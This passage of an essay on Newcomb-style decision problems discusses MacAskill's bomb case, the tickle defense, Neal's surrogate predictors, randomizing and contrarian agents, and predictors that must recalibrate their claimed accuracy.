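MacAskill's most extreme example depends on the predictor's accuracy. An agent must choose between a left box, where it can see a deadly bomb, and an empty right box that costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because its simulation of the agent chose the right box. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, and MacAskill considers it absurd to burn to death knowingly to save $100. Demski evaluates the policy from before the prediction, when an agent disposed to choose left would almost certainly find no bomb. From that standpoint, choosing left is better unless the agent values avoiding this death at more than $10²⁶. They therefore disagree about whether to judge a choice by the odds beforehand or by what the agent now knows.

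### When the choice adds no evidence

Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking in the lesion example, since smoking would be evidence of a higher cancer risk. The *tickle defense* is an attempt to avoid this conclusion. If the lesion works by causing a desire to smoke, a person who notices the desire (the "tickle") already has that evidence. Their choice then reveals nothing more about the lesion, so they may as well smoke.

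The same reasoning can apply to a surrogate. If the surrogate uses only features that the agent knows about itself, and the agent knows the surrogate's rule, the agent can work out the forecast before choosing. The values of a and b are then equal, and evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes. José Luis Bermúdez argues that realistic agents can usually get the relevant information before they choose, so evidential and causal decision theory don't really conflict. Gallow describes this argument in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed* and notes that it is closely related to the tickle defense.

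To work out the prediction, an agent needs to know both the features the predictor uses and the rule it applies to them. A language model agent has read its own prompt, but it usually won't know how a surrogate trained on prompts weighs the words. An agent might also know the rule but be unable to observe the features, such as a person's brain volume or gene variants. Neal shows that a and b can keep their population values in that case.

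Neal also calculated what participants should believe if they know their own group but are unsure how its members usually choose. Their own choice is then evidence about how the group chooses, and so about the prediction. In one example, the predictor is 70% accurate overall, and the participant belongs to a group that makes up a fifth of the population and expects its members to take both boxes more often than not. These beliefs give a = 0.769 and b = 0.713. The difference of 0.056 is 56 times the threshold, so with these prizes the tickle defense works only if the agent knows almost exactly what the predictor will do.

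When an agent chooses randomly, its choice can give it no evidence about the prediction, even if the predictor is very good. Suppose half of all agents take one box with probability 0.8, the other half do so with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly. It will be right 80% of the time, which is the noise ceiling. But an agent that knows it belongs to the first group knows that its opaque box is full, whichever choice it randomly makes.

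Neal points out that a predictor could copy an artificial agent exactly and run the copy first in the same artificial environment. For a language model, this gives a perfect forecast only if the copy uses the same random draws. If the runs are independent and the agent knows that it takes one box 70% of the time, the probability that the copy took one box is 0.7 whichever choice the agent makes (a = b = 0.7), so the agent's choice is no evidence of what the copy did.

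### Agents that act against their predictor

An agent that can work out the forecast can also respond to it. If the agent only wants money, it will take both boxes whatever the forecast is, so only a forecast of "two boxes" can be correct. A predictor that anticipates this leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that takes one box even when it can see the million, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, would get $1,000,000.

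A contrarian agent does the opposite of the forecast. If the surrogate follows a fixed rule that the agent can compute, the surrogate's accuracy is zero, and more training data or a larger network won't help. Randomizing the forecast can raise accuracy, but an agent that knows the probabilities can choose the action less likely to be forecast, which keeps accuracy at or below 50%. Neal also mentions the reverse case, an agent that takes one box if it sees the million and both if it doesn't, which makes any forecast come true.

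Surrogates that take little compute are especially vulnerable to an agent that predicts its own choice and then takes that prediction into account when choosing. An agent could run a small classifier on itself many times while deliberating, but it couldn't finish a full simulation of its own deliberation before deciding.

Agents can have good reasons to escape prediction. Gallow describes a choice between two vials, one of which contains poison. A predictor that is right 60% of the time put the poison in the vial it expected the agent to drink. For a small fee, the agent can choose by a coin toss that the predictor can't foresee, which reduces the risk of death from 60% to 50%. Paying seems sensible, but causal decision theory recommends against it. An agent equally inclined toward either vial thinks each is 50% likely to be poisoned, so the coin toss appears to offer no benefit. Gallow is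 unconvinced by the philosopher James Joyce's defense of this recommendation.

Even people who don't know the rule may respond to the predictor's reputation. Neal's predictor needs data on how people choose when they believe its accuracy is R, so it has to deceive its first participants about its accuracy. If it then can't reach R, it must start again with a lower claim, which may change how people choose. If it claims 70%, it might predict only 65% of the resulting choices correctly. If it then claims 65%, it might reach only 60%, and so on down to 50%. Neal expects the process to settle above 50.05%, because people who trust the predictor less may take both boxes more often but have little reason to become less predictable. No one has run this procedure. Anyone who trains a surrogate on choices that agents made before they knew about it would need to measure its accuracy again once the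 agents found out.
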